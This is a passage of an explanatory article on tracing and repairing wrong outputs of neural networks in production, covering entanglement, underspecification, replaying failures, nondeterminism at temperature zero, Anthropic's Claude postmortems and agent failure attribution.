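# Tracing and repairing wrong outputs of neural networks in production

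## Why a wrong output has no faulty line of code behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. A training procedure sets the weights from examples; nobody writes them by hand. Companies run neural networks in production, meaning in daily service to users, to transcribe speech, flag suspicious payments, read medical scans and, with large language models, answer questions and write code. When an output is wrong, engineers have to find out why and make a change that prevents the error without making correct outputs wrong.

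Programmers have long traced and repaired wrong outputs in ordinary software, which they call debugging. Much of what they know about debugging applies poorly to neural networks because of how a network acquires its behaviour.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure feeds the network an example, say a photograph with the label "dog", and compares the output with the label. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into a single number. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small step against its slope,

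new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

and goes on to the next example, or in practice the next small batch. After a great many steps the outputs match most of the labels. The final value of a weight is its starting value plus the sum of all those steps, so it bears the effect of a huge number of examples and keeps no record of which ones.

When a trained network runs, its weights stay fixed. The software turns the input into numbers. At each layer, it multiplies the numbers by that layer's weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results, called activations, vary with the input and are passed to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible output, which in a language model is a token (a word or piece of a word). The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network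 again to get the next token.

Language models get their weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and a score called the reward signal determines which of them training makes more likely. The score may come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. All the stages can alter the same weights, and nothing in the finished model shows which stage produced which behavior. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can therefore see a symptom but have no principled way to locate where in training the model picked it up, which reduces debugging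 to "reactive patching".

A network can overfit, which means it matches its training examples in a way that does not carry over to new cases. In the extreme form, it memorises the answers. To detect overfitting, engineers keep some cases out of training and measure the network's performance on them. In the standard test, they draw these held-out cases at random from the same source as the training examples, so the result estimates performance on similar cases and is a poor guide once users send something else. A speech recogniser trained on clean audiobook recordings may do well on new audiobooks and badly on people talking into cheap microphones. Such a change between training and use is called distribution shift.

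### Stepping to the failing line

The software researcher Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* traces a wrong output in an ordinary program, a short one that should sort the numbers a user types in. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The programmer suspects the sorting routine, and predicts that it receives the list [11, 14] and a length of 2. The program's memory instead shows [11, 14, 0] and a length of 3, so the routine correctly sorted a list that was one item too long. The programmer next hypothesizes that the call with the wrong length causes the failure, and confirms it. The line that calls the routine passes a count that includes the program's own name. Subtracting one from that count fixes the program for every list a user types.

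*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* traces every failure to an infection, Zeller's term for a wrong value in a running program's memory. It traces every infection to a defect in the program, and every defect to an input that made the program execute it. The programmer follows this chain backwards and can tell at each step whether a value is right, because everybody agrees on what is correct, for example on what a sorted list is.

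An engineer can step through a neural network line by line and will find that every line works. The same lines run for right and wrong answers, but thousands or millions of activations differ, and nobody has written down correct values for them. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers who maintain networks and concluded that existing tools often do too little to expose the underlying causes of unexpected behaviour. Some of the interviewees still relied on print statements and on checking by hand that the data had the right shape. Four interviews cannot show how common this is in industry, and Zohra and Johnson present their findings as preliminary.

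### Three weights and one wrong answer

Missing documentation is only part of the trouble. Take a model small enough to work by hand. It receives three measurements of a case, *a*, *b* and *c*, computes

score = 0.9*a* + 0.8*b* − 0.5*c*,

and answers "yes" when the score exceeds 1. For a case in which all three measurements equal 1, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.2, so the model answers "yes". Suppose the right answer is "no". Lowering the first weight by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6, brings the score down to 0.9 and corrects the answer. Lowering the second weight from 0.8 to 0.5 does the same, and so does lowering the third from −0.5 to −0.8. The table shows what each repair does to three other cases.

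| Case (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Original weights | First weight lowered | Second weight lowered | Third weight lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the failure | 1.2, yes | 0.9, no | 0.9, no | 0.9, no |
| (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.35, yes | 0.9, **no** | 1.35, yes | 1.35, yes |
| (0, 1.5, 0) | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | 0.75, **no** | 1.2, yes |
| (3, 3, 6) | 2.1, yes | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | 0.3, **no** |

All three repairs fix the failure, but each flips the output for a different one of the other cases. If "yes" was the right answer for (1.5, 0, 0), lowering the first weight caused a regression, an output that was right before a repair and is wrong after it.

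So there is no single answer to which weight was wrong, and the size of each weight's contribution does not settle it. Attribution, which assigns shares of responsibility for an output, is easy here: the first weight added 0.9 to the score, the second added 0.8, and the third took away 0.5. But changing the third weight corrects the output as well as changing the first does, even though the third pushed towards the correct "no". Any combination of changes that takes at least 0.2 off the score will also work.

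More cases with known answers would narrow the choice of repair. If (1.5, 0, 0) and several similar cases were also wrong "yes" answers, lowering the first weight would correct them all, while the other two repairs would leave them wrong. This is one reason to look for the group a failure belongs to before repairing anything, and the need is far greater in a network with billions of weights.

### Root cause as a claim about what would have happened otherwise

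Zeller defines a cause as anything about a program's run (the input, the values in memory, or the code) that someone could change so that the failure no longer occurs. A programmer can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the program again. The definition is broad enough to include the length of the list in the sorting failure, since shortening the list in memory by hand would have prevented the failure. Zeller concedes that even in ordinary code "locating a defect is equivalent to writing a correct program", because only the corrected version shows which part of the original deviated from it.

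Sorting has an agreed specification, so people rarely dispute what a corrected sorting program should do, but most of the work neural networks do has no such specification. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) observes that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on outside data.

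A failure has many causes, and a workable definition of its root cause is the earliest point at which a feasible change would have prevented this failure and others of its kind. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which an experiment can in principle check. A patch that corrects one sentence for one user does not address the root cause, because it does not prevent similar failures. Two organisations can name different root causes for the same error because they can change different things. A firm that rents a model from another company cannot alter the model's training data, so the earliest feasible change may be to the instructions the firm sends.

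Suppose a shop's assistant, built on a language model, tells a customer that returns are free for 60 days when the limit is 30. The root cause could lie in any of five places:

- **The serving system**, meaning the software and hardware that run the model for users. It may have sent the model last year's instructions.
- **The input.** The instructions may never have mentioned the limit, which left the model to guess.
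- **The network's internal computation.** The instructions gave the right figure, but the activations that carried it had too little effect on the answer.
- **The training data.** Fine-tuning may have included hundreds of old customer conversations that quoted 60 days.
- **The reward signal.** Raters may have preferred generous answers to accurate ones, so that reinforcement learning made generous answers more likely.

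The customer sees the same sentence in every case. Experiments to distinguish the cases range from resending the message with corrected instructions, which takes seconds, to retraining the model without the old conversations, which can be prohibitively expensive.

Causes in the input are easy to underrate, and they can be hard to repair even when they are in plain English that anyone can edit. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks by leaving some out of the prompt (the text given to the model) and checking the outputs automatically. The models often guessed the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to get worse when the model changed. Stating every requirement in one prompt lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long lists of instructions.

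### Entanglement

The table above illustrates what Sculley and his colleagues, then engineers at Google, called the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"). Machine learning systems mix their input signals together, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. If a model uses inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the typical values of *x*₁ change, retraining may change the weights on all the others. Adding or dropping an input, choosing different training data or adjusting a training setting can have the same effect.

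Sculley and colleagues give an example of a repair that does harm. A model takes a signal from another system that has been slightly off for years, and training has fitted the model's weights to the faulty values. When the team that owns the signal corrects it, the model's predictions suddenly shift because its weights still compensate for the old error. Each team's work looks correct when examined alone. A similar problem arises when engineers train a small second model to correct the first one's outputs, since improving the first model can then make the combination worse. Sculley and colleagues describe systems stuck in an "improvement deadlock", where no component can be improved without making the whole system worse.

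The paper summarizes practical experience and doesn't measure how much one change affects the rest of a system. "Everything" is also an overstatement. In the three-weight model, each repair left two of the three other cases unchanged, and the paper says only that the remaining weights "may all change". Because of entanglement, engineers can't assume, as they safely could with the sorting program, that a correct local repair has only local effects. They have to measure how far the effects spread in a particular network.

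### Underspecification

Entanglement makes a repair hard to contain. A second difficulty arises in training, where the data may not determine the behaviour that later fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The model an engineer gets then depends on arbitrary details.

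Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model in which a disease spreads at a rate β and people stay infectious for *D* days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. A spreading rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, however carefully the fitting is done, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second about 40%.

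To see whether neural networks behave this way, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights. On ordinary held-out photographs, their accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% because of distribution shift, the difference between training and test data. The standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points, over twenty times the earlier spread. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

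The spread depended on the kind of shift. When the researchers altered brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, all the copies scored close to 26%. But any two of them disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

BERT, a language model, showed the same pattern. The team trained it from five different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed more when scoring the similarity of sentences that paired "a man" or "a woman" with a profession. The correlation between those scores and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

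D'Amour and his colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a bad rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so retraining on those images should produce the same defect every time, whereas an underspecified pipeline produces its defect only in some runs. Retraining with a new seed can therefore help to tell the two apart, if the budget allows another run.

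The networks in these experiments are old and small, so it matters whether later networks show the same effect. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five random seeds. On a set of yes/no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty. Retraining to remove one wrong answer may well succeed but introduce a different one, without changing the overall score.

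Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a starker case in a recent speech recogniser built around a language model. They fine-tuned it on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times from the same starting weights, using a different random seed each time. The share of words it got wrong differed between the best and worst runs by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Adding 500 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups but did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning is also the usual way to repair a model, so a repaired model can vary in the same way, with little sign of it in tests on data similar to its training data.

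Larger models may also depend less on the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of language models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, while the smaller models' did not. Agreement came sooner for common words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words, so scale may help less when the error is a wrong name or dosage. Repeated pretraining is also expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), for example, released 45 additional runs for studying seeds, with models of 14 million to 410 million weights, far smaller than commercial systems.

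*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes a way to reduce disagreement among equally accurate models. It finds regions where their predictions conflict and uses separate validation data to correct the biased ones, and the paper reports less disagreement at competitive accuracy. The method needs evidence about the right answer in those regions, which the original training lacked. Underspecification can cause a failure even when no training example or weight is wrong. The root cause is then that nothing in the data or the tests ruled out the behaviour the user saw.

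## Reproducing the failure and finding the component at fault

Engineers test a suspected root cause by changing it and running the request again. This works only if they can reproduce the failure, and with a deployed model they often cannot. By the time a customer complains about an answer, the company may have edited the model's instructions, moved the traffic to other machines or switched to a newer model, and the same question may now get a correct answer.

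### What to record

Replaying a request means running it again under the original conditions. An engineer can restore only the conditions that the serving system saved, so the log has to record everything that could have influenced the output.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version | The same product name can refer to different weights from one month to the next |
| Full prompt | The model receives much more than the user typed, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages |
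| Sampling settings | They determine how the software picks each token and how much chance enters the pick |
| Hardware and software versions | The same weights can give slightly different numbers on another chip or with another version of the software |
| Tool calls and their results | A web page or database may have changed since the first run |

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.99.

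*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that traces users' complaints to faulty instructions, documents or tool descriptions. Besides the messages, the system needs the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' results, most of which a transcript of the conversation leaves out. In its reasoning, the model often mentions the document or procedure it was following, so the engineer knows where to look.

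### Changing one component at a time

Take the shop assistant that told a customer returns were free for 60 days when the limit was 30. Engineers resend the logged request unchanged, many times, and count how many answers say 60 days. This gives them a baseline. Then they change one component, keep the others at their logged values, and count again, starting with the cheapest changes:

- They send the identical request to other servers or another type of chip. If the errors stop, the fault is probably in the serving system.
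- They set the temperature to zero. If the errors stop, the model already favoured the right answer, and the random pick sometimes landed on a wrong one.
- They replace or delete one part of the prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved document. If the errors stop, that part contributed to them.
- They give the same prompt to the previous version of the model. If only the new version fails, something about the new weights matters, even if a different prompt could compensate for it.

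If the wrong answer persists through all of these changes, the cause is more likely in the network's computation or its training, where experiments take more work. Changing one component at a time can also miss a failure that needs two conditions together, such as an outdated document and an instruction to answer briefly. To check for that, engineers have to test with each condition alone, with both, and with neither.

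### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

This counting is often still necessary with the temperature set to zero. That setting removes chance from the choice of each token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

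Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it stores as 1,010. A neural network's output depends on a vast number of such sums.

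A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, has many cores working in parallel, but the routines that a language model uses to produce an answer almost never depend on which core finishes first. When researchers at Thinking Machines ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time. Engineers commonly say that a model gives different outputs for the same input because the cores finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order, but the Thinking Machines result showed that this can't be the main reason.

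The numbers a model computes depend on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the routines divide up their sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size varies with traffic, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different numbers. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one is chosen. The changed token then becomes part of the input for every later token, and the two answers can become very different.

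To measure the effect, the researchers gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team then rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical.

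The rewritten routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 seconds after some improvement. The guarantee holds only on the same hardware and software, since another chip or library version may give a different result, even if that result is just as repeatable. The experiment used one prompt and one model, so its counts are weak evidence of how often outputs would diverge for other prompts.

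Both birthplaces are correct, but runs would split in the same way between "30" and "60" days if the two were nearly tied. A company that runs its own model could use such routines to replay failures exactly. A company that uses a provider's model usually can't control how requests are batched, so it has to treat each replay as a random draw.

### How many replays are enough

The eight runs that said "New York City" are 0.8% of the total. Suppose a wrong answer in production is equally rare. If each replay independently shows the failure with probability *p*, the chance that *n* replays all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, this number has to be 0.05 or less, which requires

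*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.008, that gives 373 replays. An engineer who sees no failure in 100 replays has learned little, because 45% of sets of 100 replays would not show a failure this rare.

Showing that a change made a difference takes many more. Suppose engineers suspect that new code has doubled the failure rate from 0.8% to 1.6%. A standard approximation for the number of replays they need with each version is

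*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.008 and *p*₂ = 0.016, the test needs about 2,900 replays each of the old and new versions. Engineers can therefore save replays by first looking for a variant of the prompt that fails more often. Telling 8% from 16% takes only about 255 replays per version, though the engineers then have to check that the variant fails for the same reason as the original prompt.

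Both calculations assume that the replays are independent. If the fault affects a few servers and all 373 replays go to one healthy server, the engineers have sampled only one server.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language models, began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the company's serving system, which were all active at once by the end of that month.

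The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the system spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

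The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong servers, its later messages tended to go there too. So some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and an engineer who sent a prompt from a healthy conversation again could easily have kept reaching healthy servers. The misrouted share also differed between platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

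On August 25, Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers found the cause and reversed the change on September 2.

Engineers had noticed signs of the remaining fault in December 2024, when the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where they should have picked it. They added a workaround, and in August 2025 they found an explanation. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, had converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Parts of the calculation then produced different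 results for which token was most probable, and the servers could drop that token.

In late August, the engineers deployed new sampling code that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly. This search should have been inaccurate only about very improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar case, in which correcting one component does harm because another had been compensating for its error.

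The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran just before or after the search, and with whether debugging tools were on. The engineers reduced the problem to a small piece of code that they could send to the compiler's developers. The code gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. Only the chip and its compiler differed between the two runs, which ruled out the model as the cause.

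Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in the model Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. Complaints about another model, Opus 3, fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic reversed the change there on September 12. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, so it is only suspected there, but they reversed the change anyway as a precaution. They also switched to an exact search, accepting a small loss of speed.

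### Why it took a month

Anthropic's tests had not shown the decline users were reporting. According to the postmortem, one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still complete a test task after a bad token. The tests were also noisy, and a fault in 0.8% of requests could have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. A test that doesn't pass through the same routing as users' requests can't detect a routing error. Anthropic has since promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

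Privacy rules also slowed the work. They limit Anthropic engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't see the prompts they needed to replay. The company says it will build tools to investigate complaints without weakening users' privacy.

Because the faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints together looked like random deterioration. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's seemingly routine change to the traffic. It would be useful to compare a graph of complaints with a list of every change to the serving system, showing when each change was made and what share of traffic it affected.

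### Three changes to Claude Code

A similar wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code, began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again names three causes. The company immediately ruled out the servers that run the models, so it looked at the product built around the models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users preferred the better results, and the company restored the old default on April 7. The code worked as its developers intended, but they had misjudged what users wanted.

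A change to Claude Code on March 26 contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, developers wanted to delete this reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools.

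The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and few testers wait that long. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the customer version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A log of the exact text sent to the model should have shown that the reasoning was missing.

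The last change, on April 16, was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two different models. The company deleted the instruction on April 20. It says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing one change at a time can miss such interactions.

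The three repairs changed a setting, a program and a prompt, and none required retraining a model. If engineers had fine-tuned the model on corrected versions of the sessions in which it seemed forgetful, they would have trained it to cope with missing text while the program kept deleting text.

Anthropic wrote both postmortems, and in each it denies deliberately making its models worse, a claim it had an interest in supporting. The technical detail, including dates, rates and code, makes them more useful than most such statements.

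### Failures in systems that act in many steps

Claude Code is an agent, a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results before deciding what to do next. When something goes wrong, an ordinary program often stops with an error message, but an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may not become visible until many steps later. So even when engineers know that the fault lies in the model and not the serving system, they still have to find the step where the run went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution.

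*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause of a failed run as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success. To test step *k* experimentally, one keeps everything before it unchanged, replaces step *k*, and lets the model redo all the later steps.

The word "earliest" is necessary because several steps usually qualify. Suppose the shop's assistant searches for the returns policy, opens last year's page, writes "60 days" in a note, and then answers the customer. Opening the right page, writing a correct note, or giving the correct answer would each have prevented the error. Without a rule for choosing among these steps, we could always blame the final one, since replacing a wrong answer with the right one always fixes the error.

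*DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to choose among the candidate steps. When several qualify, it selects the one that explains the failure most directly. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. *DeFA* selects step 16, as human annotators did. Someone who could improve the retrieval might still prefer to work on step 12.

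Sometimes a failure has no single decisive fault. If an agent makes two unrelated mistakes and either alone would spoil the result, correcting only one won't fix it. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore limit their study mainly to failures with one decisive fault, and acknowledge that real failures can have several.

A re-run may also succeed by chance, even if the replaced step was harmless, because language models often succeed on a second attempt at a task they have just failed. Zhu and colleagues study only problems that the model both solved and failed within eight attempts, so a fresh start always had some chance of success. A fair test also continues the run several times from the same step without any correction and compares the success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this statistical approach, having the model redo a step and measuring how much the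 distribution of outcomes shifts. So far, its author has checked the method only against artificial examples with known causes.

### Restarting a run from the middle

To re-run an agent from step 40, engineers have to restore its environment as well as the conversation, because the agent may have edited files, sent messages or changed a database. If it deleted a file at step 12, correcting step 12 in the log doesn't bring the file back, and a model that reads the corrected log will look for a file that no longer exists. Engineers can save snapshots of the whole environment as the agent works, or start from the beginning and repeat every recorded action up to step 40.

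Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that a snapshot can replay consistently without reproducing the original run. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies of each snapshot, all restored with the same random seed, always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

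The snapshots had left out how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position, every restored run matched the original. Comparing restored runs only with each other would never have caught the error, so a replay system also needs to compare them with the original run. The practical importance of the error is less clear, because the final result was the same in every condition and the experiment, which didn't include a model, couldn't show whether such divergence would change a real agent's behaviour.

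Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite an experiment in which researchers changed only the apparent source of a false claim. When they moved the claim from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a stored memory, the rate at which the model openly corrected it rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A replay that pastes an agent's earlier reasoning into a user's message may therefore change the behaviour it is meant to reproduce.

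### How often current methods find the right step

Re-running an agent from every step takes a lot of computation, so most methods give a language model the log and ask it to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of this ability. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so part of a method's measured error may reflect debatable labels.

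The model identified the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it was shown the whole log. It identified the exact step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it was shown one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged over the same kinds of runs, would score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

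These figures come mostly from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models with better tools do better on related tasks. Deng and colleagues studied assistants that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. An assistant may lose a fact months before anyone asks about it, and the logs run to tens of megabytes. The researchers therefore recorded each run as a graph linking every stored item to the operations that created, changed or used it. They labelled the faulty operation in 160 failures. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, found it in 18.75% of cases when given the log as plain text, which was too long for the model to read in full, and in 46.25% when given a tool for searching the recorded operations.

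Results varied widely between systems around that average. With the search tool, GPT-5.4 found the right operation in 87.5% of failures in a simple system that stores messages and looks them up, but in only 7.5% of failures in a system that keeps rewriting one long summary. In a separate test that left out the summary system, the model found 44% of the faults by following the links in the graph. This rose to 58% when the researchers also gave it a description of the system and the original messages containing the answer, both of which developers often have.

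Zhao and colleagues report a higher figure, 72.7%, for finding the faulty step in 60 failed runs. But they generated the runs artificially, with planted faults and at most 16 steps, so accuracy on production logs could be lower.

Zhu and colleagues' method, HPFA, uses no human labels. It has the model attempt the same problem repeatedly until it has one success and one failure to compare. It maps which steps depend on which, works backwards from the correct answer to a step that both attempts share, and looks at where the failed attempt diverged after that. It then replaces each suspicious step and re-runs the rest. If no replacement works, it moves further back and tries again.

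Within five rounds, HPFA found a step whose replacement corrected the outcome in 64.6% of failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53.4% on a set of programming tasks. The better of two earlier methods reached 30.9% and 16.8%. On a second programming set, HPFA reached 23%. On simple arithmetic problems, which take about eight steps, HPFA did slightly better without its map of dependencies (81.4%) than with it (76.9%). All the mathematics and programming results come from a small model, Qwen3-8B.

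HPFA's 64.6% and the 14.2% on Who&When measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy has more than quadrupled. HPFA's figure counts every repair that changes the outcome from failure to success, including lucky re-runs. On Who&When, an answer is correct only if it names the step that the experts chose, even if replacing a different step would also have saved the run.

HPFA also needs a successful attempt and a way to check answers, which engineers may lack for a failure in production. Zhu and colleagues used HPFA's results to train a second model that sees only the failed attempt. Qwen3-8B corrected 19.3% of the 83 mathematics problems it had first got wrong when given the second model's diagnosis, compared with 11.9% when it diagnosed its own mistakes.

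Methods that are often wrong about a single failure can still be useful across many. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for one five-agent system, all three of their methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures. Deng and colleagues used their attributions to decide which of a memory system's prompts to rewrite, and the system's score on a set of questions rose from 59.1% to 66.7% after three rounds. Without attribution, the same process lowered the score to 44.7%.

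## Comparing groups of users, model versions and reward signals

If a wrong answer persists when engineers change the server, sampling settings and prompt, its cause probably lies in the model's training. A group of similar failures is better evidence about training than a single failure, which many different faults could have produced. Any cause proposed for the group has to account for why these cases fail and others don't.

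### Splitting the traffic

Engineers can start by splitting requests by whatever the logs already record, such as the user's language, the topic, the model version or a setting the user chose, and comparing the groups. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) defines two measures that help to pick out the groups worth investigating. The error rate is the share of a group's cases that fail, and the error coverage is the share of all failures that fall within the group. Both are needed because a group of three requests that all fail has an error rate of 100% but may contain very few of the failures, and a group of all requests has an error coverage of 100% but doesn't narrow down the cause.

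Sometimes engineers know only shares. If a group makes up a share *s* of the traffic and contains a share *c* of the failures, the failure rate inside the group is

(*c* / *s*) / ((1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*))

times the rate outside it. Suppose 10% of the shop assistant's conversations are in Spanish, and 40% of its wrong answers about returns occur in them. Then (0.4/0.1) / (0.6/0.9) = 6, so a Spanish conversation is six times as likely to go wrong.

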